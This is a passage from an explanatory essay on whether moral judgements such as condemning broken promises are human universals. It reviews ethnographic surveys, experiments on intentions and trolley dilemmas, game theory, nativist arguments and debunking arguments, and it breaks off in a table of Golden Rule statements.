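Whether 4.9 or 14 per cent is the right figure for sixty partly related societies depends on the question. If someone drew sixty names at random from a complete list of the world's societies, 4.9 per cent would be a valid limit on the share of exceptions in that list, however closely its societies were related, because the random draw makes the cases independent. But the enthusiast wants to know about human nature, and so about how often a society with a separate history would lack the judgement. For that purpose, three societies with one history are closer to one trial than to three, and 14 per cent is closer to the right figure.

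A single exception refutes the claim that every society shares an intuition, but it hardly affects the claim that nearly all do. If a researcher finds one exception among sixty independent societies instead of none, the upper limit on the share of exceptions rises only from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent, which is still compatible with a near-universal.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

The best-known survey of this kind is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). It treats morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. The seven came from game theory rather than from the ethnographies, so they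 are close to pre-specified issues.

Curry and colleagues used the archive's sample of sixty societies. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, some of them by a trained ethnographer who stayed more than a year and knew the language. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Coders then decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A paragraph counted as positive if it described the behaviour as right, virtuous or a duty, or described its opposite as wrong. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as positive. A paragraph counted as negative if it described the behaviour as sinful, shameful or forbidden.

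Curry and Mullins coded all the paragraphs and kept the 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded only those. The third coder's decisions matched theirs 87 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing resources, because the third coder had included ordinary sharing. The three coders then discussed every discrepancy until they agreed. They had differed over whether a paragraph expressed a judgement, but never over whether a judgement was positive or negative, so subjective coding probably affected the number of observations more than their direction.

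Of the 962 observations from 761 paragraphs, 961 were positive. The last column below applies the formula for undetected exceptions to the societies with evidence, as if they were independent and randomly chosen.

| Behaviour | Positive paragraphs | Negative paragraphs | Societies with evidence | Exceptions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 | 6% |
| Helping the group | 127 | 0 | 44 | 7% |
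| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 | 7% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 | 9% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 | 8% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 | 28% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 | 5% |

The figure of 961 out of 962 overstates the evidence, because many of the paragraphs describe the same society. Sixty societies and seven behaviours make 420 pairs, and the coders found evidence for 264 of them, or 63 per cent. They found evidence for all seven behaviours in only two societies, the Libyan Bedouin and the Taiwan Hokkien, and for just one behaviour each in the Somali and the Khasi of India. Still, the evidence was entirely positive in 263 of the 264 pairs. This is a much better result than the enthusiast's one unanimous column, because even a tenth of the pairs going the other way would have counted heavily against the theory.

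The exception comes from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that people there admire open theft because it shows dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe people in Chuuk as valuing respect for property, so Curry and colleagues count the society as conforming. They explain the admired theft as a conflict in which one cooperative trait, displaying strength, outranked another, respecting property. Their theory allows for such conflicts because it predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act only if it gets in the way of some larger cooperation. A defender who used that condition freely could explain away any counterexample, but Curry and colleagues needed it for only one paragraph, so their overall result doesn't depend on it.

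The survey offers only limited evidence about promises. Its codebook lists fulfilling a contract as one example of reciprocity, alongside trusting someone, paying a debt, taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise. A society with a single paragraph praising revenge therefore counts among the 43 societies. Curry and colleagues did not count honesty separately, and they name it among the moral phenomena their theory has yet to explain.

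### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software in *Moral universals*. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases for each of the seven behaviours. The reciprocity lists, for example, include both "kept her promise" and "break her promise". A program then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that belonged to each list. It covered 9,653 paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labelled as about ethics, containing about 1.6 million words on 256 societies. Another 75 societies in the archive had no such paragraphs.

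The share of moral words varied little between regions of the world and between foragers, herders and farmers. Alfano and colleagues calibrated the program on the sixty societies that people had already coded, so that they could use word counts to estimate which societies hold which values. The program matched the human coders on about 80 per cent of paragraphs, but in most of those the value was absent. The human coders had found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The program flagged 579, and 469 of these were false alarms. It predicted that 58 per cent of the sixty societies value fairness, but the human coders had found evidence of this in 15 per cent.

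Across all 256 societies, the predictions range from 47 per cent for fairness to 90 per cent for group loyalty. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program makes similar errors everywhere, so the true figures for the other 196 societies must be about the same as for the original sixty. That seems doubtful for reciprocity, which the program predicted in 88 per cent of the sixty but only 69 per cent of the rest. The extra societies also came from the whole archive, with no rule against including related peoples, so the effective number of independent societies is well below 256.

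A more basic limitation is that counting words cannot distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The software therefore measures how often ethnographers discuss a subject in moral terms. The evidence that people approve of the behavior still comes almost entirely from the sixty societies.

The most useful part of the study may be the passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves, because they contain apparent counterexamples. According to one source, Bedouin of the Arabian desert are proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun adults in Pakistan encourage children to steal from other houses and regard success as a sign of self-reliance. An ethnographer found that the !Kung San of southern Africa, who were not in the sample of sixty, "attach no value to fighting", have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and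 see healers as their heroes.

Alfano and colleagues think these cases show values competing with one another. That is plausible for the admired thefts, since the thief's daring is praised in the texts. It is less convincing for the !Kung, because the ethnographer describes the ideal as absent, not as outranked by something else. The !Kung might still admire courage in a hunter. Even if they don't, they are a problem only for the claim that every society values bravery, not for the weaker prediction that no society condemns it. The original survey had evidence on bravery from just 32 societies, so it could easily have missed a few peoples like the !Kung.

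### What the ethnographic record can hide

Blank cells are the most obvious weakness of these surveys. For 156 of the 420 pairs of society and value, Curry and colleagues found no moral judgement either way. They found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (the correlation was 0.43), and reasonably conclude that many blanks reflect thin coverage. But thin coverage also hides exceptions. If ethnographers had recorded only half of the exceptions, finding none in sixty independent societies would still be compatible with exceptions in up to 9.7 per cent of societies, instead of 4.9.

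The opposite bias is also possible. An anthropologist who found a people who despised parents for feeding their children would surely have written about it, whereas one who found the usual approval might not have bothered. Silence would then be weak evidence that a society shared the usual view. The strength of that evidence depends on the behaviour and nobody has measured it, so the safest course is to leave societies with no record out of the count and report how many there are.

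The ethnographic record also depends on who wrote it. Two ethnographers disagree about whether the Navajo feel obliged to return favours. One reports that the Navajo must repay every debt. The other reports that they regard help as free and have no conception of a moral obligation to reciprocate. A coder would take whichever account they read first as a fact about the Navajo.

How people respond to a wrong may not show everything they think about it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well when they reason about wrongs, including incest. Yet they expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. They separate the question of blame from the question of what incest would do to society, which troubles them more. Even a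 careful observer who described only the repairs could wrongly conclude that Malagasy people ignore intention, as anthropologists have claimed some societies do, and count them as an exception to a universal intuition.

Broad categories make agreement easier to find, just as "wrongful killing is wrong" did. The codebook counts both taking revenge and accepting an apology as reciprocity, so a society that demands vengeance and one that urges forgiveness can both score as positive. The entry on theft requires only that people not steal from their own group. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so a slaveholder who condemns the theft of slaves respects property by the survey's definition. Curry and colleagues also accept that narrower categories would have turned up in fewer societies.

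Finally, people can share a list of values and still disagree about what to do, because they rank the values differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family outranked the group in some societies and the group outranked family in others, but they could not measure this with yes/no coding. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Both presumably valued family and property. Two societies that both approve of keeping promises may likewise disagree about whether a man should break his word to a stranger to help his brother.

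With these limits, the two surveys support the claim that, for most of the seven categories, people nearly everywhere judge at least some of the behaviour favourably. Such a judgement would be an existential universal, or close to one. The surveys give no evidence that people everywhere make it equally readily, which an accessibility universal requires.

### Asking people what makes someone good or bad

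Purzycki and colleagues let people answer in their own words instead of relying on ethnographers or ready-made categories. About 650 people at eight field sites listed up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone bad. The respondents included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Vanuatu and townspeople in the Russian republic of Tyva.

They scored each answer by its place in the list. If a person lists $n$ items, the $k$th one scores

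$$\frac{n+1-k}{n}$$

so the first of five items scores 1 and the last scores 0.2. Averaging over everyone, with a zero for people who did not mention the item, gives a measure of how readily it comes to mind. Apart from answers that merely repeated the question, theft led the list of bad behaviours with 0.26, followed by dishonesty (0.16) and violence (0.15). Generosity (0.18), helpfulness (0.17) and honesty (0.14) led the good ones.

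Theft was the most common answer overall, but only 235 of 650 people mentioned it. It was the top answer at four sites. The Hadza put murder first, Mauritians violence, Tyvans dishonesty, and the people of Marajó in Brazil a kind of arrogance that ignores other people's opinions. Honesty varied even more. Among people who also played a game described below, 40 of 76 Indo-Fijians in Lovu listed honesty as something that makes a person good, but only 1 of 76 people in inland Tanna, Vanuatu, did.

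This is some of the best evidence on accessibility, and it counts against a strong universal. People in inland Tanna may still care about lying, though, because someone asked for five items leaves out much of what they believe. Free lists have the opposite bias to the UNESCO survey, whose ready-made rights invited agreement. They show what matters most to people but often miss what nobody would dispute.

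The game tested whether people's lists matched their behaviour. Each player privately sorted thirty coins into two cups according to rolls of a die, and could cheat to favour themselves or their own community. People who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules, though religious beliefs predicted honest play better.

### Intentions in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) tested whether people everywhere judge a harm more severely if the person meant it, as many psychologists had assumed. The researchers read short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Each story described a theft, a poisoning, a bodily injury or the breaking of a food taboo, done either on purpose or by accident. Listeners rated how bad the act was, what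 others would think of the person who did it, and whether that person deserved punishment.

Intentions affected moral judgments in every society, but by very different amounts, and in some places they made no difference for some kinds of wrong. The Fijian villagers of Yasawa stood out for rating intended and accidental acts almost alike. Yasawans have norms against speculating about other people's reasons, which might explain this.

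In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a critique of the study, Sperber (2016) offers a more mundane explanation. The Yasawans rated all the acts near the middle of a five-point scale, perhaps simply because they thought this was the proper way to answer. He adds that the theft in the story takes place between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other, and that they are known to regard stealing from tourist resorts as more acceptable than stealing from fellow villagers. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might account for some or even all of the variation, and that comparable data from many societies are valuable even before anyone can explain them.

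The free lists give Sperber's doubt some support. When Purzycki and colleagues asked Yasawans what makes a person bad, theft was their most prominent answer. People who name theft first when asked about badness probably don't regard it as morally middling, so their ratings are weak evidence that they ignore intentions.

Barrett and colleagues conclude only that reasoning about intentions is available to people everywhere but that people don't always use it in the same way, which makes it an existential universal. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts, so a difference in degree was perhaps to be expected.

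How harshly people judge a wrong can depend on its distance as well as the intention behind it. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority had approved it. This limits what agreement can show about a universal intuition, because people may agree about promises between neighbours but care much less about promises between foreigners.

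### Sacrificial dilemmas in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad et al., 2020) used a far larger sample and a much narrower question. Visitors to a website judged the two trolley puzzles from the PhilPapers Survey (diverting the trolley with a switch, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it) and a third that falls between them. In the third, the switch sends the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main line, so it would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it.

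Overall, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice with the switch, 72 per cent with the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The percentages varied considerably between countries, but acceptance fell in the same order in all 42. Three dilemmas can be ordered in six ways. A severe correction for Galton's problem might count the 42 countries as only five independent cases. If each case's order were random, all five would match with probability $6^{1-5}$, or about 1 in 1,300, so chance is not a serious explanation.

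The result shows that a universal can lie in how people compare cases even when there is none in their verdicts. About half the participants would accept pushing the man, so the judgement that pushing him is wrong is not a human universal. But across societies, people find pushing harder to accept than diverting. The features of the case shift judgement in the same direction, though the size of the shift varies. On the scale of universals, this is stronger than mere existence and looks like a functional universal, at least among the kind of people who took part.

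The 70,000 participants were volunteers with internet access who had found a website about moral dilemmas, so they cannot represent societies without the internet. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. The willingness to make such sacrifices therefore also exists outside industrial societies, but testing the order of the three dilemmas requires judgments of all three from more small-scale populations.

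### Punishing on other people's behalf

A moral judgement may also show in how people treat offenders. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues looked for punishment in which someone other than the victim penalises the offender. Some anthropologists had argued that this is rare in small societies. Garfield and colleagues went back to the archive's sample of sixty societies and extracted 15,380 paragraphs on offences and sanctions. They drew 3,961 of these at random, and at least two coders independently read each one. They counted a society as having a form of punishment only if two coders had confirmed evidence of it in at least two paragraphs about that society.

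By this standard, 94 per cent of societies had third-party punishment (90 per cent interval 88.5 to 97.4), after statistical adjustment for disagreement between coders. Such punishment did not require courts or police. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for instance, the camp punishes offenders with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes force.

| Who punishes, and for whom | Share of societies |
|---|---|
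| Victims punish for themselves | 67% |
| Anyone else punishes | 94% |
| For the community in general | 93% of those with third-party punishment |
| For their own kin | 39% of those with third-party punishment |
| For friends or allies | 9% of those with third-party punishment |

The figure for victims is a useful check on the method. Retaliation by victims is missing from the record in a third of societies, probably because ethnographers wrote down public punishments and left out private ones, as Garfield and colleagues suspect of the record in general. The 6 per cent of societies without confirmed third-party punishment may also have had such punishment that went unrecorded.

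The study supports a near-universal practice, and probably an existential universal, since people everywhere seem able to punish a wrong done to somebody else. It doesn't support a stronger level of universality, because whom the punishment protects varies with social structure. Punishment on behalf of kin was somewhat more common where kinship organises more of life, and punishment on behalf of the community was more common where societies have more specialised roles and political institutions. The study also doesn't establish any shared verdict, since two societies can both punish strangers' offences and disagree about what counts as an offence. Garfield and colleagues decline to call their findings universal features of human punishment and present them as patterns in the ethnographic record.

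This survey and the one by Curry and colleagues used the same archive and the same sixty societies, so both depend on what the archive's ethnographers noticed or missed, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. To test independently whether people everywhere condemn breaking promises, it would be better to ask about promises directly, in societies outside the sixty.

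## Separating a shared intuition from other causes of worldwide agreement

Suppose researchers surveyed hundreds of societies and found that people in every one condemned breaking a promise. The judgement would then be a moral universal, but the survey would not explain why people agree. Locke denied in *An essay concerning human understanding* that any principle is innate, and in the chapter *No Innate Speculative Principles* he answered people who argued from universal consent. Even if all mankind agreed on something, he wrote, that would not prove it innate if they could have come to agree in some other way.

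Locke thought keeping contracts was the moral rule most people seemed to agree on, since even robbers keep their word to one another. But they do so for convenience, because a gang whose members cheated each other would fall apart. A highwayman who deals fairly with his partner and then kills the next honest traveller doesn't hold justice as a principle.

Locke also argued that the rule of keeping contracts is not innate because his Christian, his follower of Hobbes and his pagan philosopher give different reasons for it. An innate rule would need no reason, he thought, just as nobody asks why a thing is what it is. This argument is weaker than his point about consent, because people may feel that something is wrong and look for reasons afterwards. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, write that most people decide within a second or two whether a man should steal a drug to save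 his wife, and search for arguments when asked to explain. Locke's three men might likewise be giving different explanations for the same feeling.

### Four explanations

At least four things could make a moral judgement nearly universal. Natural selection may have given people a disposition to make it. Separate societies may have faced the same practical problem and found the same solution. The judgement may have spread from a common source. Or people everywhere may have recognised a moral truth.

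Singh gives versions of the first three possibilities for cultural traits in general. Some cases are easy to explain, such as the spread of dogs, or smiling, which seems to develop in all typical humans whatever their surroundings. But researchers still struggle to separate biology from cultural transmission even for music, which they have studied closely. The fourth possibility, that people agree because they are correct, applies to moral judgements but not to traits such as keeping dogs.

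### How self-interest can produce a rule about promises

Two farmers each promise to help with the other's harvest. Helping is tiring, and each would like to get help without giving any. The table shows what one harvest is worth to the first farmer, and the second farmer's position is the same.

| | The second farmer keeps his promise | The second farmer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The first farmer keeps his promise | 3 | 0 |
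| The first farmer breaks it | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the farmers deal with each other only once, each gets more by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Two selfish farmers will therefore both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability $w$ that they will deal with each other again. The second farmer keeps his promises until the first breaks one, and after that never helps him again. If the first farmer always keeps his word, he can expect a total of $3/(1-w)$. If he breaks it at once, he gets 5 and then 1 from every later harvest. Keeping his word is at least as good when

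$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5+\frac{w}{1-w}$$

which simplifies to $w \ge 1/2$. If the chance of another harvest is 90 per cent, keeping his word is worth 30 to him and breaking it is worth 14.

The farmers don't have to work this out. In an imagined village, some people (keepers) follow the second farmer's policy and the rest (breakers) always break their promises. Villagers pair up at random, and after each harvest there is a 90 per cent chance of another. A keeper gets 30 with another keeper and 9 with a breaker, while a breaker gets 14 with a keeper and 10 with another breaker. Keepers do better on average once they make up more than one in seventeen of the village. If villagers copy whoever is doing well, promise-keeping will spread from that point, even though nobody was born with a rule about promises.

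Locke describes how a habit could lead to a moral judgement. Everybody gains when other people keep their word, so everybody has a reason to praise the practice and "cry up that for sacred". Children who grow up hearing this praise may sincerely believe that breaking promises is wrong, without calculating what they would lose by doing so.

Even so, a common problem doesn't guarantee a common solution. In a village where fewer than one in seventeen are keepers, breakers do better and promise-keeping dies out. The same arithmetic applies to evolution as to learning. If the numbers stood for surviving children, and people inherited their policies instead of copying them, a village that started with enough keepers would evolve an inborn tendency to keep promises. Haidt and Joseph explain people's readiness to reciprocate in roughly this way. So a rule's usefulness doesn't show whether people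 discovered it or natural selection built it in.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations do lead us to expect different things elsewhere.

| | Evolved disposition | Separate discovery | Common source | Moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When children make the judgement | Often before much teaching | After meeting the problem, or after teaching | After teaching | Once they can understand the reasons |
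| Judgements on cases nobody taught them | Similar everywhere | Follow the practical benefits | Vary, except where the teaching spread | Similar among people who reason well |
| If the practical problem disappears | The judgement tends to last | It tends to weaken | It lasts while people go on teaching it | It lasts if the reasons still hold |
| Where the judgement appears | Everywhere, including among isolated peoples | Wherever the problem arises | Along routes of migration, trade and conquest | Wherever people have reflected enough |

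None of these tests is decisive alone. One is to check what happens when the practical problem disappears. Haidt and Joseph distinguish the situations that a mental mechanism evolved to handle from those that now trigger it. People who evolved to resent cheats in joint ventures also get angry at broken vending machines, though a machine can't cheat anybody and nobody gains by resenting it. We would expect such misfires from an evolved disposition.

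But customs can outlast their purpose too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute the difference to a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violence had helped deter cattle thieves. Their descendants kept the attitude after most of them no longer had cattle to protect. A judgement that weakens when circumstances change could also still have an evolved basis if, like jealousy, it varies with its surroundings.

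Locke thought that for almost every moral rule, there was a whole society somewhere that had rejected it. The exceptions were the rules that a society needs to hold together, and he noted that people commonly neglect even these when dealing with other societies. This pattern fits the idea that societies discovered these rules separately, because people who will never meet again have little to gain by keeping their word. But natural selection in small groups might produce the same pattern.

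Geographical comparisons are better at revealing a common source. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar income per head held similar values throughout, which suggests that shared circumstances matter. Nearby countries' values also became more alike over time, as they would if values spread from neighbour to neighbour. Such comparisons don't help with a judgement that everyone shares, because it doesn't vary between countries. The most useful evidence would then come from long-isolated peoples, since a rule that missionaries or traders spread should be missing among those they never reached.

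### The case for an inborn morality

Nativists hold that evolution has built some moral knowledge, or a readiness to acquire it, into the human mind. The legal scholar John Mikhail defends an influential version that proposes a universal moral grammar, based on the theory that children learn language so easily because they are born with some of its structure. Moral nativists argue that the lessons children receive are too few and unsystematic to account for the fine moral distinctions they come to make. Philosophers call this the poverty of the stimulus argument.

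In *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Mahlmann (2023) thinks that careful moral judgements follow principles of equal treatment, concern for others and respect, including a ban on using a person merely as a means. He argues that this ban best explains why people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Few parents teach their children about trolley dilemmas, yet in 42 countries, participants' acceptance of sacrificing one person to save others followed the same order across the three dilemmas.

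But a learner might reach such distinctions without an inborn principle. Suppose a child is scolded ten times, always for causing harm and never for merely allowing it. If her parents forbade both, and she did both equally often, the probability that all ten scoldings would be for causing harm is 1 in 1,024. She can reasonably infer that her parents forbid only causing harm, although nobody told her so. A nativist can reply that to infer this, she must already distinguish causing harm from allowing it and consider rules about each. The dispute is then about which categories children start with, and agreement among adults will not settle it.

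Mahlmann also distinguishes competence, the underlying ability to judge, from performance, which other factors can disturb. Alcohol blurs a person's sight without changing how human vision works, and self-interest can similarly distort a moral judgement. He therefore recommends studying dispassionate judgements and artificial cases, and leaving out heated issues such as abortion. This method is sensible for studying how a moral faculty works, if there is one. But agreement on the remaining cases is poor evidence that morality is universal, because the method has excluded many of the cases on which people disagree.

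Haidt and Joseph propose, more modestly, that people are born prepared to learn some moral reactions. People easily learn to fear snakes but hardly ever flowers, and cultures can strengthen or weaken the fears that come easily. Haidt and Joseph suggest four similar moral sensitivities, to suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Each culture then builds its own virtues on these sensitivities. For example, a readiness to resent cheats might become a local ideal of trustworthiness.

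In "Intuitive Ethics", Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph looked for universal moral intuitions by listing the social situations that five works on human and primate behaviour describe people or chimpanzees as judging. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They argued for purity separately. Their method resembles inferring a universal intuition from agreement among five moralists, and it has a similar weakness. Scholars in neighbouring fields have often read one another, so their agreement may not be independent. Two of the works set out to describe cultural differences, and their support counts for more than that of the two that were looking for universals.

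Preparedness partly answers one of Locke's objections, which was that if "innate" means only that people are capable of learning something, then every truth anyone learns is innate. The claim that some lessons are *easier* than others is more specific. It implies, for example, that children should need fewer lessons to condemn cheats than to condemn people who whistle indoors, and that teaching them to admire cheats should be difficult. Testing these predictions would give better evidence about promises than the analogy with snakes does.

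### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence of early moral judgement comes from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants aged six and ten months watched a climber try to get up a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, most chose the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, the three researchers concluded that the ability to judge individuals by how they treat others is innate.

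That paper's rival explanation is that infants liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by setting the bouncing against social cues. She reports that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which supports the social interpretation.

Replications have been less encouraging. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. A result that low would occur about once in 7,000 tries if four in five infants preferred helpers, but about once in six if three in five did. The experiment is strong evidence against a large preference under those conditions, but not against a small one. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially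 Look at Helpers* lists several other failed replications, but reports that infants did look more at helpers and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching.

Even if six-month-olds reliably prefer helpers, they may have learned to do so from half a year of being fed and comforted by helpful people. Locke similarly argued that infants can tell sweet from bitter long before they can talk, but only because they have tasted both. Liking a helper is also different from judging that people ought to help, and even more different from having a view about promises.

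### From an instinct to a rule

Even a well-established instinct may not explain a related moral rule. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, rejects the popular theory that the taboo on sibling incest comes from an evolved sexual aversion to people one grew up with. The aversion is to childhood companions rather than to siblings as such. It also affects only what a person wants to do, and not wanting to do something is no obvious reason to forbid others to do it, as the taboo does.

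Promises raise the same difficulties. Natural selection might well have made people hate being cheated, but the judgement in question is that a stranger who breaks a promise to another stranger does wrong. To account for that judgement, a nativist has to either posit a broader disposition or explain how people turned a private resentment into a public rule.

Cofnas thinks people enforce the rules that serve their interests, which depend partly on inborn preferences. He also thinks all societies have enforced a few general rules since our species began, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group. People who couldn't live by these rules suffered for it, so a tendency to acquire them may have become partly genetic. On this view, people first discovered the rules and later evolved a disposition to accept them, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two explains the agreement.

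Variation between societies is the oldest objection to nativism. Locke accepted that people can break a rule they know, but thought that no rule could be innate if a whole society openly allowed people to break it. His best example was the duty of parents to preserve their children, which seems as natural as any other. Yet the Greeks and Romans abandoned unwanted infants without remorse or blame.

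A nativist can answer that culture overrode the disposition without removing it. Haidt and Joseph describe American students who felt disgust at a story about eating one's dead pet dog, though their culture had no rule against it and they struggled to justify their reaction. If the nativist is right, the feeling could be universal even though the verdict is not. That would answer the objection to nativism, but it would not support the claim that people everywhere judge abandoning infants to be wrong.

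### Whether a universal judgement is likely to be true

Suppose now that everyone does condemn breaking promises. Does their agreement make it more likely that breaking them really is wrong?

Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* sets four conditions for treating an apparently self-evident proposition as certain: its terms must be clear, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such propositions, and there must be no serious disagreement about it. If two people reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. If neither has more reason to suspect error in the other than in himself, both should move towards neutrality. This is how disagreement can undermine a claim to self-evidence. Agreement can't establish such a claim, because someone who believes a thing only because everyone else does has not seen for himself that it is true.

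Sidgwick thought that most common-sense moral rules fail his test because they lose general acceptance once someone makes them precise, as the rule against killing did. He also warned that custom can feel like insight, since people often recognize what is polite as quickly and clearly as they recognize what is right, even though it is polite only because polite society thinks so.

Some philosophers argue that agreement can also be evidence for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths and that we can know some of them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends realism by pointing out that societies have moved over the centuries towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence. Every country has outlawed slavery, and Europe's murder rate has fallen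 from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Democracy and votes for women have spread, while support for torture and conquest has declined.

Huemer argues that rival explanations cannot account for the shift toward liberal values across cultures. He says the changes came too fast for genetic evolution, as with the decline of racism in America in the 1960s. Calling them cultural does not explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction on so many issues. He argues that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly come to see this, much as scientists in different countries came to agree about the age of the earth.

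Huemer's argument offers little support to someone who treats worldwide agreement as evidence of a shared moral intuition, because it relies on values that were not universal for most of history. Huemer is suspicious of beliefs that evolution could easily have produced, such as the belief that one's own children matter more than other people. He trusts liberal values partly because they run against such biases. An ancient, universal and useful judgement in favour of keeping promises would not have that advantage.

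Huemer's critics offer other explanations of the trend. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that most people dislike being abused and resist when they can. Hunter-gatherers overthrew their tyrants, and modern majorities have done something similar on a larger scale. People also find it easier to empathise with strangers as societies become safer. He argues that neither self-interest nor empathy depends on the existence of moral truths. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, adds that societies with similar economies and technologies face similar problems of cooperation, and that changes on one issue encourage changes on others. These explanations would make the coincidence that impressed Huemer less surprising.

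The recent evidence for convergence is also mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found that values moved apart worldwide between 1981 and 2022, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries drew away from the rest. This doesn't disprove the trend that Huemer traces over centuries, because the surveys cover only forty years and societies can move in the same direction while the gap between them grows. But it does mean we can't assume that the rest of the world is catching up with rich Western countries.

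### Why an inborn belief can be weaker evidence of truth

Kelly argues that if an inborn belief in God spread only because it aided survival, its universality is no evidence that it is true. The same applies to moral beliefs. Suppose a reader gives a moral belief a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks it would have a 60 per cent chance of becoming universal if it were true and a 20 per cent chance if it were false. Learning that the belief is universal then raises the probability that it is true to 75 per cent.

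If biologists now discover that the belief is inborn, and that natural selection would have given it to everybody whether or not it was true, then its universality is equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 down to 1, and the reader's confidence in the belief should return to 50 per cent. The discovery does not show that the belief is false, and other reasons for holding it may be as good as before.

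The drop to 50 per cent depends on the claim that selection would have favoured the belief even if it were false. That claim would be wrong for many beliefs. Our ancestors benefited from believing that cliffs are dangerous because cliffs *are* dangerous, so the evolution of that belief is no reason to doubt it. The belief that breaking promises is wrong is harder to defend this way, because condemning promise-breakers helps a group cooperate whether or not breaking promises is objectively wrong.

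A realist could reply that early humans worked out some moral truths by reasoning and enforced them for so long that people evolved to find them obvious. Cofnas (2020) describes this possibility but thinks it probably didn't happen. Someone who thinks that breaking promises is wrong *because* it destroys useful cooperation could give another reply. On that view, the evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine the judgement, since the damage that led selection to favour it also makes it true.

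## The Golden Rule as a worked case

The best-known agreement between moral teachers is the Golden Rule, which says that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Confucius, Jesus and the Buddha disagreed about God, the family and the use of force, yet each is credited with a version of the rule. The table gives seven early statements, the last two in paraphrase.

| Source and approximate date | Wording | Form | Whom it covers | Place in its tradition |
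|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucius, *Analects* 15.24, 5th to 4th century BCE | "What you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others" | Negative | No stated limit, but later readers applied it within ranks | One word to guide a whole life |
| *Mahabharata*, a Sanskrit epic, 400 BCE to 400 CE | "Do naught unto others that would cause you pain if done to you" | Negative | No stated limit | The sum of duty |
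| Buddhist *Dhammapada* 129–130, in writing by about the 1st century BCE | "Putting oneself in the place of another, one should not kill" | Negative | All who fear violence | A reason for non-violence |
| Hillel, a Jewish sage, about 10 BCE | "What is hateful to you, do not do to your neighbor" | Negative | The neighbour, whom some took to be a fellow Jew | The whole Torah, or Jewish law |
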